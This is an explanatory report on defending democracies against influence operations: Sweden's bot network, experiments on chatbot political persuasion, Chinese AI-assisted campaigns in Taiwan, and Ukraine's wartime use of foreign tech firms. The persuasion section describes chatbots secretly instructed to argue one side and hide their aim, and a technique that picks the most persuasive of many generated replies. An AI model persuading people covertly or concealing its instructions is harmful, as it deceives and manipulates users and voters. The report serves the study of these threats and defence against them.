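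The agency concluded that a state had bought the network from a company in East Asia that sells such services through the messaging app Telegram. It did not name the state and had made no definitive technical attribution. Some of the accounts had appeared in earlier campaigns aimed at the United States, China and Taiwan, probably for other customers.

Staff at the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, found the first accounts after taking part in an exercise led by the agency. This is a good result for whole-of-society defence, which relies on many organisations watching their own surroundings. The agency then traced the wider network and, together with the Post and Telecom Authority, alerted X. The company decided that the accounts had broken its rules and closed them in summer 2026, more than a year after the network became active.

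Sweden could not have closed the accounts itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to limit the risks from coordinated disinformation, but an American company still made the decision to close them. The Psychological Defence Agency also has fewer foreign partners than it used to. Its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025*, notes that the United States had shut down its units for countering information influence and announced it was leaving a European centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats.

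Nobody has measured whether Holiday changed any opinions. Before the election, the Psychological Defence Agency judged that Sweden was not a priority target for Russian influence and had faced much less activity over the past year than in 2022 and 2023.

### How far a chatbot can move people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, ran the largest trials of AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models. The persuasive models argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by 9.4 points in the average condition. One month later,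 between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. The most effective strategy was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person added just 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. It found no clear gain from interaction, unlike the British trials, which were far larger.

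Fact-checking rated 81 percent of claims across all the conversations as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and inaccuracy did not seem to add to it. A model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one without that instruction.

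An attacker doesn't need a frontier model to persuade people. The researchers had a small open-weight model generate at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and a second model pick the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model arguing for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9, about four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections, according to Polskie Radio. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, which are closer to Sweden in size. Canadians who talked to a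 model arguing for one of the two main candidates were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for that candidate than those who talked to a model arguing for the rival. In Poland the difference was 6 to 9 points. About a third of the effect in the American experiment remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

A newer trial measured behaviour as well as attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive conversation with a chatbot made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures, so studies of attitudes alone may be a poor guide to behaviour.

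### From a conversation to a national campaign

These trials measure how a persuasive AI affects people who have agreed to discuss politics with it for several minutes. The participants were paid, and in the election experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The trials don't show how many people would have such a conversation in ordinary life, or how much of the effect would remain after they heard arguments from friends, newspapers and the other side's chatbots.

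The effect of an AI persuasion campaign on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. As a rough calculation, a campaign that drew 1 percent of voters into a conversation and changed the vote of one in ten of them would shift 0.1 percent of the electorate, and perhaps a third of those people would still hold their new preference a month later. A shift that small might matter in an extremely close race, but it would not have changed Sweden's 2022 result, when the two political blocs finished less than one percentage point apart.

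Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

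The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden version had few chances to persuade because it raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of participants never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it still moved much less than participants in the open conversation.

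This is the best evidence so far that laboratory results overstate the danger from a chatbot that people use every day. It applies less well to a foreign state, which would not usually control such a chatbot. A state might instead plant biased material where chatbots search for answers, and Velez and colleagues acknowledge that this could have larger effects than their method. In Sweden, one in ten people and one in four first-time voters ask AI services about politics or social issues, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Швеція готується протистояти спробам втручання штучного інтелекту у вибори* (2026).

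None of these experiments covers networks like Holiday. Holiday replied in public to arguments already under way, so it did not have to wait for anyone to raise a subject. But its replies were short, and people could scroll past them. It also argued both sides, probably to make Swedes angrier with one another rather than to win them over to a policy. A trial that measures support for a policy would miss that harm.

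### Prebunking, teaching and labels

Prebunking means warning people about a manipulation technique before they meet it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist William McGuire, who compared it to vaccination in 1961 because a weak dose of a misleading argument should help people resist a stronger one later. In the online game Bad News, players take the role of someone spreading misinformation and learn the usual tricks. Afterwards they rate tweets that use those tricks as less reliable.

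*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that prebunking helps people tell reliable from unreliable content. But five other studies, with 7,286 participants, found that people who had learned to spot emotional manipulation were no better at telling true from false unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns posts, headlines and videos, not conversations.

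Prebunking has modest benefits outside the laboratory, and they fade. When researchers from Cambridge, Bristol and Google ran short prebunking videos as YouTube advertisements in 2022, viewers became about 5 percent better at recognising manipulation techniques. The effect of the game Bad News lasted three months when researchers retested players regularly, but faded within two months when they didn't. A brochure every six years is therefore unlikely to keep people alert, although yearly exercises might.

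Media-literacy teaching has a similar record. In 2020 the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues gave people a short list of tips for spotting false news. The tips improved Americans' ability to distinguish mainstream from false headlines by about 26 percent, and some of the gain remained several weeks later. The same tips did not help people in rural India, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

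Labeling content as AI-generated does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, written messages moved opinion by 9.74 points, and a label made no significant difference even though nearly everyone who saw it believed it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in conversation. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot just before the EU began requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Opinion moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 with one. Participants learned little from the label, because at least 98 percent already knew they were talking to a machine.

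A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the instruction to hide its aim. Opinion in this group moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. Such a notice is difficult to use in psychological defence because it has to come from whoever runs the chatbot, and a hostile state won't provide one.

Anybody can give a general warning, and it seems to work about as well as a more specific one. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48 percent. Also telling them which way the model would argue did not significantly increase the benefit. But participants read the warning immediately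 before the conversation and gave their opinions right after it. Neither team tested whether the protection lasts, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that it could weaken as people get used to such notices.

### Whether people can recognise the attack

The fourth condition for total defence is that people can recognise an attack. They mostly cannot recognise AI persuasion from the text itself, because the arguments are fluent and most of the factual claims are true. David Rand, who worked on both of the large 2025 trials, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission" (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). A reader who checks every claim and finds it correct may come away more persuaded than before. Personal tailoring worries many people but is a smaller problem, since it added very little in the British trials.

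Some of the official Swedish advice is out of date. The agency tells people to look for signs of machine translation, obviously AI-generated profile pictures and names full of random letters and numbers. Yet by its own account Holiday had learned to joke and to write with more polish. People who rely on these signs may trust a well-written fake account because it lacks them.

The agency's other advice is sounder because it doesn't require readers to identify a fake. It tells people that anyone can cheaply buy likes, views and followers, that a network may make an opinion look more common than it is, and that they should compare social media with other sources. Like the warning that worked in the trials, it tells people about motives and methods before they read anything. But even that warning removed only about half of the persuasive effect.

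Organisations can recognise a campaign more easily than individuals because they can see patterns. A single sarcastic reply is unremarkable, but a press office that knows its normal traffic can notice hundreds of similar accounts arriving at once. The agency recommends that organisations learn what is normal in their channels and decide beforehand how to respond to fake accounts. A private conversation between a chatbot and one voter leaves no such pattern for outsiders to see. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect hidden instructions by asking a chatbot the same questions over time. This would require specialists, and the company that owns the chatbot could make their work easier or harder.

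### Whether warnings lower trust in accurate news

Critics of prebunking and media literacy object that people who constantly hear about manipulation may also stop believing true reports. This would be a serious problem in a war, when authorities need people to follow instructions. Awareness is already high in Sweden, where 64 percent of adults thought it likely that foreign actors would try to influence the country in 2026, according to Euronews' *How Sweden is fighting AI bots and Russian influence at the polls* (2026).

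Good evidence supports the objection. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues published experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Common remedies such as fact-checks and media-literacy tips reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones. Guess and colleagues had earlier found a smaller effect of the same kind. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a related problem with chatbots. People who thought a chatbot was politically biased were less willing to accept its arguments, even though it was explaining the consensus view of economists.

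However, the meta-analysis of 33 prebunking experiments found no general rise in distrust. Orchinik and Rand's warning lowered trust in generative AI by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. But they did not measure trust in news, so their result is weak evidence on this objection.

The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile given how much of what people read is true. Suppose that 95 of every 100 reports a person sees are accurate, and that a warning makes the person reject one more of the five false reports and two more of the accurate ones. The warning would count as a success in most experiments, because it leads the person to reject an extra 20% of the false reports and only about 2% of the accurate ones. Yet the person would make one more mistake per 100 reports than before. Prebunking is therefore most useful where manipulation is common, and a government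 that warns about everything all the time may do harm.

This favours warnings that also say where to find reliable information, as Sweden's do by directing people to the authorities, television and newspapers. Researchers have not yet tested whether such directions prevent the loss of trust. It also favours the ban on judging domestic opinion, since an agency that never corrects a Swedish politician is harder to portray as partisan. But the ban slows the agency's response. Estonia's proposed 24-hour limit for disclosing cyber incidents would be hard to apply to a network like Holiday, whose accounts held the same opinions as many real Swedes. If the agency had warned the public before tracing the accounts, it would have cast suspicion on those people too.

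## Taiwan: AI-assisted influence campaigns and the public response

Some of the accounts in Sweden's Holiday network had appeared in earlier campaigns aimed at Taiwan, which faces far more of this activity than Sweden does. Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, and China claims it as its own territory. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, sees Beijing as the main threat to the island. The Kuomintang (KMT), the largest opposition party, thinks dialogue with Beijing makes war less likely. Chinese propaganda can therefore repeat opinions that many Taiwanese sincerely hold, and a government that warns against it can seem to be attacking the opposition.

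### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025 Goldstein and Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University in the United States, published internal papers from the Beijing company GoLaxy in *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy has roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and monitors public opinion for Chinese officials and companies. The papers, which run to 399 pages, describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow online debates, build profiles of individuals and write posts tailored to each person.

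Taiwan was one of GoLaxy's main interests. The Taipei Times (2026), citing the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab, reported that the company kept a database of Taiwanese politicians' careers, homes, education and religion. In December 2023, a month before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy recommended messages that could exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

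The papers are probably genuine. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked them, and former American officials said US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. GoLaxy removed references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. The company denied building a bot network or doing any election work, and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation that the Chinese government controls it directly.

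The papers are much weaker evidence of what GoLaxy actually did. Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and a company describing its product to customers has reason to exaggerate. Goldstein and Benson nevertheless wrote in an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". The New York Times could not tell from the papers whether the company had used GoPro to generate and spread propaganda automatically, or whether its campaigns had worked.

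Later research supports the more cautious reading. Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, reports that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage of development and that fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. She describes GoLaxy as one of many competing firms in an industry that arose to monitor and steer opinion inside China. Most of these firms' systems still depend on human operators.

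### Synthetic audio in the 2024 election

On election day, January 13, 2024, audio clips appeared on YouTube in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had dropped out of the race two months earlier. Microsoft suspected that the clips were AI-generated and attributed them to a Chinese group it calls Storm-1376, also known as Spamouflage. The company said it had never before seen a state-backed group use AI-generated material to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube removed the clips before many people heard them.

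This attribution is fairly strong because Microsoft had followed the group's accounts for years, and in 2023 Meta separately linked the same network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. But outsiders cannot check most of the data either company used.

Another recording is harder to attribute. In August 2023 Taiwanese journalists received a clip in which Ko Wen-je, a third-party candidate, seemed to disparage the DPP's candidate, Lai Ching-te. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau judged that the voice was probably synthetic. This kind of analysis can show that a recording is fake without showing who made it. A domestic rival could have produced the clip as easily as a foreign state.

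### The campaigns of 2026

Before the local elections of November 28, 2026, the BBC's verification team and the Taiwanese news organisation The Reporter investigated a network that had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarises their findings. The videos had drawn tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote. Some claimed that President Lai held an American green card and would flee if war broke out. The most widely shared video put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs.

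The investigators had several reasons to suspect China. Some of the accounts had links to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau (NSB), had previously accused of influence operations. Accounts that claimed to be Taiwanese used simplified characters, which people in Taiwan do not normally write, and many gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. They also posted mostly during office hours, which suggests paid staff but doesn't indicate their nationality, because China and Taiwan share a time zone. The link to Borderless is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show who paid for the work.

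Vanderbilt and Doublethink Lab studied another set of accounts in October and November, using a tool that looks for differences between human and automated writing. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) reports that researchers believe groups aligned with the Chinese government control the accounts. Many accounts first posted about food, animals and celebrities and added politics later. Some spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram before turning to politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform. Others combined AI-generated images with text written by human operators.

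In August, experts told Radio Free Asia to expect AI-driven conversations aimed at particular voters (*Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow*, 2026). The new study found no evidence of the precise targeting that GoLaxy had described, according to Webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). Without such targeting, the attackers may not have lost much persuasive power, since personal tailoring added little to persuasion in the British trials.

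The clearest proof that someone used AI to write for Taiwanese readers is part of a prompt that a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles, accidentally left in a published post. It was an instruction to rewrite the text in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history, according to *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026).

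Platforms can often attribute a network more confidently than outside researchers because they can see payments and connection records. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had removed a network originating in China whose members used Taiwanese internet addresses to hide their location. They spent about $15,000 on advertising, paid in Hong Kong, Chinese and Taiwanese currency. Jao notes that this network seems to have relied on manual work. The best-attributed campaign of the year therefore appears to have used little or no AI, while the evidence about who ran the AI-heavy campaigns is mostly circumstantial.

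### What the official counts measure

The NSB recorded 28,216 fake accounts in 2024 and 45,590 in 2025, an increase of 62 percent (Taipei Times, 2026). In early April 2025, it reported more than 510,000 "controversial messages" and about 3,600 suspicious accounts for the year so far (Taipei Times, 2025). A year later, it reported 860,000 messages and about 13,000 accounts (Taipei Times, 2026). The message count passed 2.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, about 48 percent more than a year earlier (AsiaOne, 2026).

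These numbers are a rough guide to activity. Part of the rise may come from better detection, and the bureau counts "disputed" messages as well as false ones, so the total may include opinions and accurate statements. Its director-general, Tsai Ming-yen, told legislators in May that the bureau looks for accounts without normal friend connections or mutual followers (Taipei Times, 2026). This is a sensible test for fake accounts, but a Taiwanese marketing firm could create accounts that look the same. The bureau also said the messages it counted in early 2026 were made with generative AI, which is difficult to establish for hundreds of thousands of short texts.

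*Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, said it was hard to determine whether election disinformation originated in China because the people responsible hide their locations. By November 16 the police had handled 251 cases and passed on 145 of them for further investigation. Those 145 cases involved 193 Taiwanese suspects, which suggests that the problem is domestic as well as foreign.

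### From the presidential committee to the volunteer

In June 2024 Lai announced a Whole-of-Society Defense Resilience Committee, which first met that September. He chairs it, and its members include ministers, business people and representatives of civil groups. It works on civilian training, supplies, energy and other critical infrastructure, medical care and shelters, and the protection of information, transport and financial networks. The committee held a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and a field exercise in the city of Tainan in March 2025. That July, the government combined its air-raid and disaster drills into "urban resilience" exercises, held alongside the main annual military exercise.

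In November 2025 the defence ministry began sending a civil defence handbook to households. Like the Swedish brochure, it tells people to treat any report of their country's surrender as false.

For everyday rumours, ministries try to reply within an hour or two, with a short text and pictures that are easy to forward. In February 2020, for example, a rumour that mask production was using up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. Premier Su Tseng-chang posted a cartoon of his own backside with a reminder that everyone has only one, next to a table showing that the two products use different materials. Audrey Tang, later the digital minister, said the buying died down within a day or two. The government could answer this rumour quickly because it knew where the materials came from and nobody's political identity depended on the answer.

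Independent organisations check claims that the government is in no position to judge, including claims about itself. The Taiwan FactCheck Center, founded in 2018, employs journalists and takes no money from governments, parties or politicians. Doublethink Lab hired extra fact-checkers for the 2024 election. But an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) questions whether a decentralised system can expand fast enough to answer AI-generated stories one by one. It cites a practitioner's warning that Taiwan might end up "doing autopsies", examining false stories only after they have spread.

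Cofacts, a volunteer project started in 2016, works inside LINE, the messaging app that most Taiwanese use. Rumours there spread through private chats, which neither the government nor researchers can see. A user who receives a doubtful message forwards it to the Cofacts chatbot, which looks for a match in a public database. If volunteers have already answered the claim, the chatbot sends the user the reply and its sources within seconds. If they haven't, the user can add the message to the database, where any volunteer can write a reply and others can rate it.

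Cofacts is one case in which more participants strengthen the defence. Each user who forwards a message helps to reveal what is circulating, and the next person to ask gets a faster answer. In 2023 Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman of Cornell University compared Cofacts with two professional Taiwanese services and found that it was generally faster and about as accurate. Its main weakness is that it answers only people who ask. Someone who already believes a story has no reason to forward it, and the correction reaches only the person who asked, not everyone in the chat.

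### A false story that survived its correction

In the summer of 2019, critics in Taiwan claimed that Tsai Ing-wen, then president, had never earned her doctorate from the London School of Economics (LSE). They pointed to gaps in the university's library records. Her office produced documents, which fact-checkers could compare with the university's records. In October the LSE confirmed that it had awarded the degree in 1984. Checking the claim took a few months, even though a single institution could settle the question.

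Seven years later, the network that the BBC and The Reporter investigated revived the claim in AI-generated videos that also mocked Tsai by showing her dancing. Taiwanese critics had already made the claim, so the people behind the videos did not have to invent it. Fact-checkers can answer it in minutes with the LSE's old statement, but they have to reach a new audience each time it returns.

Exposing the network took longer than checking the story. Its videos had been circulating since May 2025, but the investigation appeared about eighteen months later, four days before the vote. Candidates can respond faster to individual fakes. When a mock film poster showed the KMT mayor of Taipei, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating his opponents, his campaign office filed a police report and issued a denial.

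### Effects on the public

Many of the accounts that Taiwan flags have almost no audience. In November officials flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Of 2,400 examined in one government report, 74 percent gave China as their location, and they fell into 27 clusters with similar names. Meta removed the accounts but said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers. Taiwanese officials say such accounts begin with harmless topics like fortune-telling and attack the government later, so these may have been meant to influence the election even though they had not posted about it. Removing them early may have prevented some harm, but nobody can tell how much.

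Other material did reach people. Officials reported about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos and drawn 2.35 million comments, shares and other interactions, or roughly 1,100 per video. After the election, CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reported Doublethink Lab's finding that posts from 100 suspected accounts had attracted more than 25 million views. That exceeds Taiwan's population, but one person can account for many views, and some views may have come from abroad or from bots. View counts also don't show whether viewers believed the posts.

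The 2024 election results also cannot settle whether the Chinese influence effort worked. Lai won the presidency with 40 percent of the vote, but his party lost its majority in the legislature. After eight years in government, the party could have lost seats for many other reasons. The New York Times found former officials and experts divided on the question.

Surveys of the beliefs that China tries to change also cannot separate the effect of propaganda from other causes. An Academia Sinica survey found that the share of Taiwanese who considered the United States trustworthy fell from 45 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2023. Chinese propaganda promotes that distrust, but people may also have been reacting to American policy. In October 2024, 68 percent of respondents to a poll by the government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research said they would be willing to fight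 if China attacked. This suggests that years of propaganda had not destroyed the will to resist, although people who say they would fight may not do so.

*Do Total Defense Strategies Increase State Resiliency?* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) compared countries including Taiwan, Singapore, Finland, Sweden and Estonia. It found that trust in government was higher after countries adopted total defence, by as much as 21 percent, but it found no statistically significant gain in resilience. The study shows only correlation, and its resilience indices cover government performance in general, so they could easily miss a population's ability to withstand false stories.

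The most useful missing figure is how many people who saw a fake also saw its correction. Researchers could ask voters whether they had seen the green card story, whether they believed it and whether they had read a rebuttal. They should also ask about trust in elections and intention to vote, because officials say the aim is often to make people "grow disgusted with democracy" and not vote.

### Defence in a divided democracy

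The government says China exploits political divisions and that society has to resist together. The opposition accepts that foreign interference exists but accuses the DPP of using the Chinese threat to discredit its critics. KMT legislators have also questioned the legal basis of Lai's resilience committee, which he created by presidential decision. The opposition's suspicion has some basis, because the DPP has often campaigned locally as Taiwan's defender against China, though it did so much less in 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Local Elections* (2026).

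Civil groups have trouble staying out of this dispute. Puma Shen co-founded Doublethink Lab and Kuma Academy, which teaches civilians first aid and how to recognise disinformation, and then entered politics for the DPP. His career gives KMT supporters a reason to doubt research that finds China attacking his party, even when the evidence is sound. Publishing the data and running joint investigations with organisations that have no stake in Taiwanese politics, such as the BBC, would help.

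Sweden's rule that its agency acts only against foreign influence is hard to apply in Taiwan, because each side can blame the other for the same material. In October, posters praising Shen spread across Facebook pages. Hou Han-ting, a councillor from the small pro-unification New Party, implied that they were paid propaganda from Shen's own campaign, while experts warned that disinformation can include "fake support" for a candidate. Voters have no practical way to find out who paid for such a poster.

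Taiwan has been reluctant to settle these disputes by law. In 2022 the communications regulator drafted a bill that would have let agencies ask courts to restrict unlawful content and have platforms attach warnings to it in the meantime. Opposition politicians, internet users and free speech advocates objected, and the government shelved the bill within weeks. Taiwanese ministers have nothing like the power Singapore's ministers have to order corrections. This makes the government's rebuttals easier to ignore but harder to portray as censorship.

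Fighting fraud may offer more common ground, since supporters of every party lose money to scams. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026) draws lessons for countering Chinese influence from Taiwan's anti-fraud initiative. A 2024 law requires large platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements. Verification could also expose a network like the one that bought Facebook advertisements in three currencies, without officials having to judge whether its opinions were acceptable. It would do little against the accounts on Threads, which spread their messages without buying advertisements.

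## Ukraine: foreign technology companies in wartime defence

Ukraine is not a small state. It had about 40 million people before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 24, 2022, and is the largest country wholly in Europe. But it has practised whole-of-society defence through almost five years of full-scale war, and foreign companies have played a larger part in that defence than Cold War planners expected. Ukraine's experience shows how much such companies can do for a country under attack, and what happens when the companies or their government change their minds about helping.

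### Moving the state's data abroad

Until the week before the invasion, Ukrainian law required government data to be stored on servers inside the country. The servers were in government buildings, where missiles could reach them. Parliament changed the law on February 17, 2022, and Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) describes the change as permission to "evacuate" critical data to data centres across Europe.

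The law was less clear. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, pointed out that between the bill's two readings legislators had added wording that barred the processing of legally protected personal data in data centres outside Ukraine. The firm thought legislators had not intended such a broad ban. On March 12 the government issued a wartime order that explicitly let ministries host state registers abroad.

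On the day of the invasion, Amazon staff met Ukrainian officials over lunch at the embassy in London, where they drew up a paper list of the applications to save, according to The Stack. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reports that Amazon then sent three Snowballs, rugged storage devices, from Dublin through Poland. They reached Kraków on Saturday morning, two days after the lunch, and Ukraine that night. Ukrainian technicians copied data onto them and transferred it to Amazon's data centres.

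By the fourth month of the war, Amazon had moved more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data for 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies. The data included the land registry and records of people's degrees, which refugees needed to prove their qualifications. PrivatBank, which serves about 40 percent of the population, moved 270 applications from 3,500 servers in less than 45 days.

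Microsoft's effort reached 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. The company says the transfer took place within ten weeks, but its president, Brad Smith, said that 16 of 17 ministries had moved "within days", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Ukraine conflict is 'the first hybrid war'*. He may have been counting ministries that had completed only part of the transfer.

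The companies paid for most of this themselves. Microsoft committed $107 million in free technology services to the move, out of $239 million in total help for Ukraine by June 2022. Amazon also provided its services for free at first.

The evacuation soon proved useful when one of Russia's early missile strikes hit a government data centre. Microsoft concludes that a country's digital resilience in war depends on moving data abroad quickly, and warns against relying on "sovereign" data centres at home. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the alternative, but the missile strike supports it. Estonia had placed copies of its registers in Luxembourg in peacetime, whereas Ukraine had to move its data while Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv.

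Storing copies of data abroad doesn't keep intruders out, however. In December 2024 hackers broke into the justice ministry's registers of property, companies and births, and the ministry took them offline. Restoring them all took about a month, during which many people could not sell a home or register a business. A pro-Russian group claimed it had also deleted backups in Poland.

### Help against cyberattacks and outages

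Hours before the invasion, Microsoft detected a program called Foxblade that was destroying data on Ukrainian computers. Microsoft updated its virus detection and contacted Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser on cybersecurity, who helped it warn other countries, according to Lawfare. By June 2022 the company had seen Russia's military launch such attacks against 48 Ukrainian agencies and enterprises.

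Microsoft says the defences mostly held. It credits better threat intelligence, some of it produced with AI, and software that can send a new protection to every connected computer as soon as an analyst writes it. In April 2022 the Slovak firm ESET worked with Ukraine's national response team to stop an attack on electrical substations. Google gave Ukrainian websites free protection against denial-of-service attacks and sent air-raid alerts to Android phones.

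It is uncertain how much credit the companies deserve. Jon Bateman reviewed the evidence for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2022. He also saw exceptional defensive work, but thought Russia's limited cyber capacity might partly explain the result. Russia had planned for a short war, and a better-prepared attacker might have done more damage.

Later attacks did succeed. In December 2023 hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million subscribers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the network since at least May. Some customers could have switched to a rival network, because the three main operators had agreed in March 2022 to carry one another's customers when a network failed. But so many people tried to switch at once that the other networks struggled. The agreement needed no foreign company,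 and any country could arrange a similar one in peacetime.

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became the most important service provided by a foreign company. On the morning of the invasion, a cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on the American company Viasat's satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, publicly asked Musk for help. Musk activated Starlink within hours, and the first terminals arrived on February 28. They kept hospitals, power companies and army units connected when Russia destroyed cables and masts.

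SpaceX donated some of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, but allies paid for many of them. USAID bought some of the first terminals, and in September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon that it could not keep funding the service indefinitely. The Pentagon signed a contract in 2023. Poland also bought many terminals, and its foreign minister said in March 2025 that it was paying about $50 million a year for subscriptions.

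### Volunteers, an app and battlefield data

Ukraine had a large technology industry before the 2022 invasion, and Ukrainians contributed a lot to the country's defence without being asked. Volunteers had been building drones and software for the army since 2014. One volunteer group created the first version of Delta, a digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers. Within days of the invasion, two Ukrainian companies made a phone app for air-raid warnings.

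The government could also reach citizens through Diia, an app it had launched in 2020 for identity documents and public services. After the invasion people used Diia to claim emergency payments, register as displaced and report damage to their homes. They could report Russian troops through a chatbot called eVorog ("e-enemy") by logging in with their Diia identity. The login made it harder for Russia to flood the service with false sightings. A separate app let people report a passing missile or drone to air defence crews by pointing their phone at it and pressing a button.

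Diia was useful in wartime because millions of people had already installed it. A government that launched a similar app after an invasion would have to persuade frightened people to install it while the enemy circulated fake versions.

The war has also produced data that AI developers cannot get elsewhere. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage by December 2024, according to Reuters. Developers use such footage to train models that recognise vehicles, choose targets or steer a drone after it loses its radio link. In January 2026 Fedorov, who had just become defence minister, said allies would be able to train their models on Ukrainian data. The data gives Ukraine something to offer the foreign companies and governments it depends on.

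### The American pause of March 2025

In early March 2025, days after President Volodymyr Zelensky and President Donald Trump quarrelled publicly at the White House, the United States stopped military aid and intelligence sharing to press Ukraine towards a peace agreement. CIA Director John Ratcliffe confirmed the intelligence pause on March 5, according to The Kyiv Independent. Ukrainian forces lost access to satellite images from the American company Maxar on March 6 (Seyler, 2025). The United States resumed intelligence sharing on March 11, during talks in Saudi Arabia.

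The Kyiv Independent's *What Trump's intelligence sharing pause cost Ukraine* cites an estimate that 80 percent of Ukraine's intelligence came from abroad, most of it from the United States. Maxar could photograph an important site every three to four hours, which let Ukrainian troops see a Russian convoy coming. American data also guided HIMARS, an American rocket system that Ukraine used against ammunition depots and supply routes. Without that data, Ukrainian crews had to find targets with their own drones.

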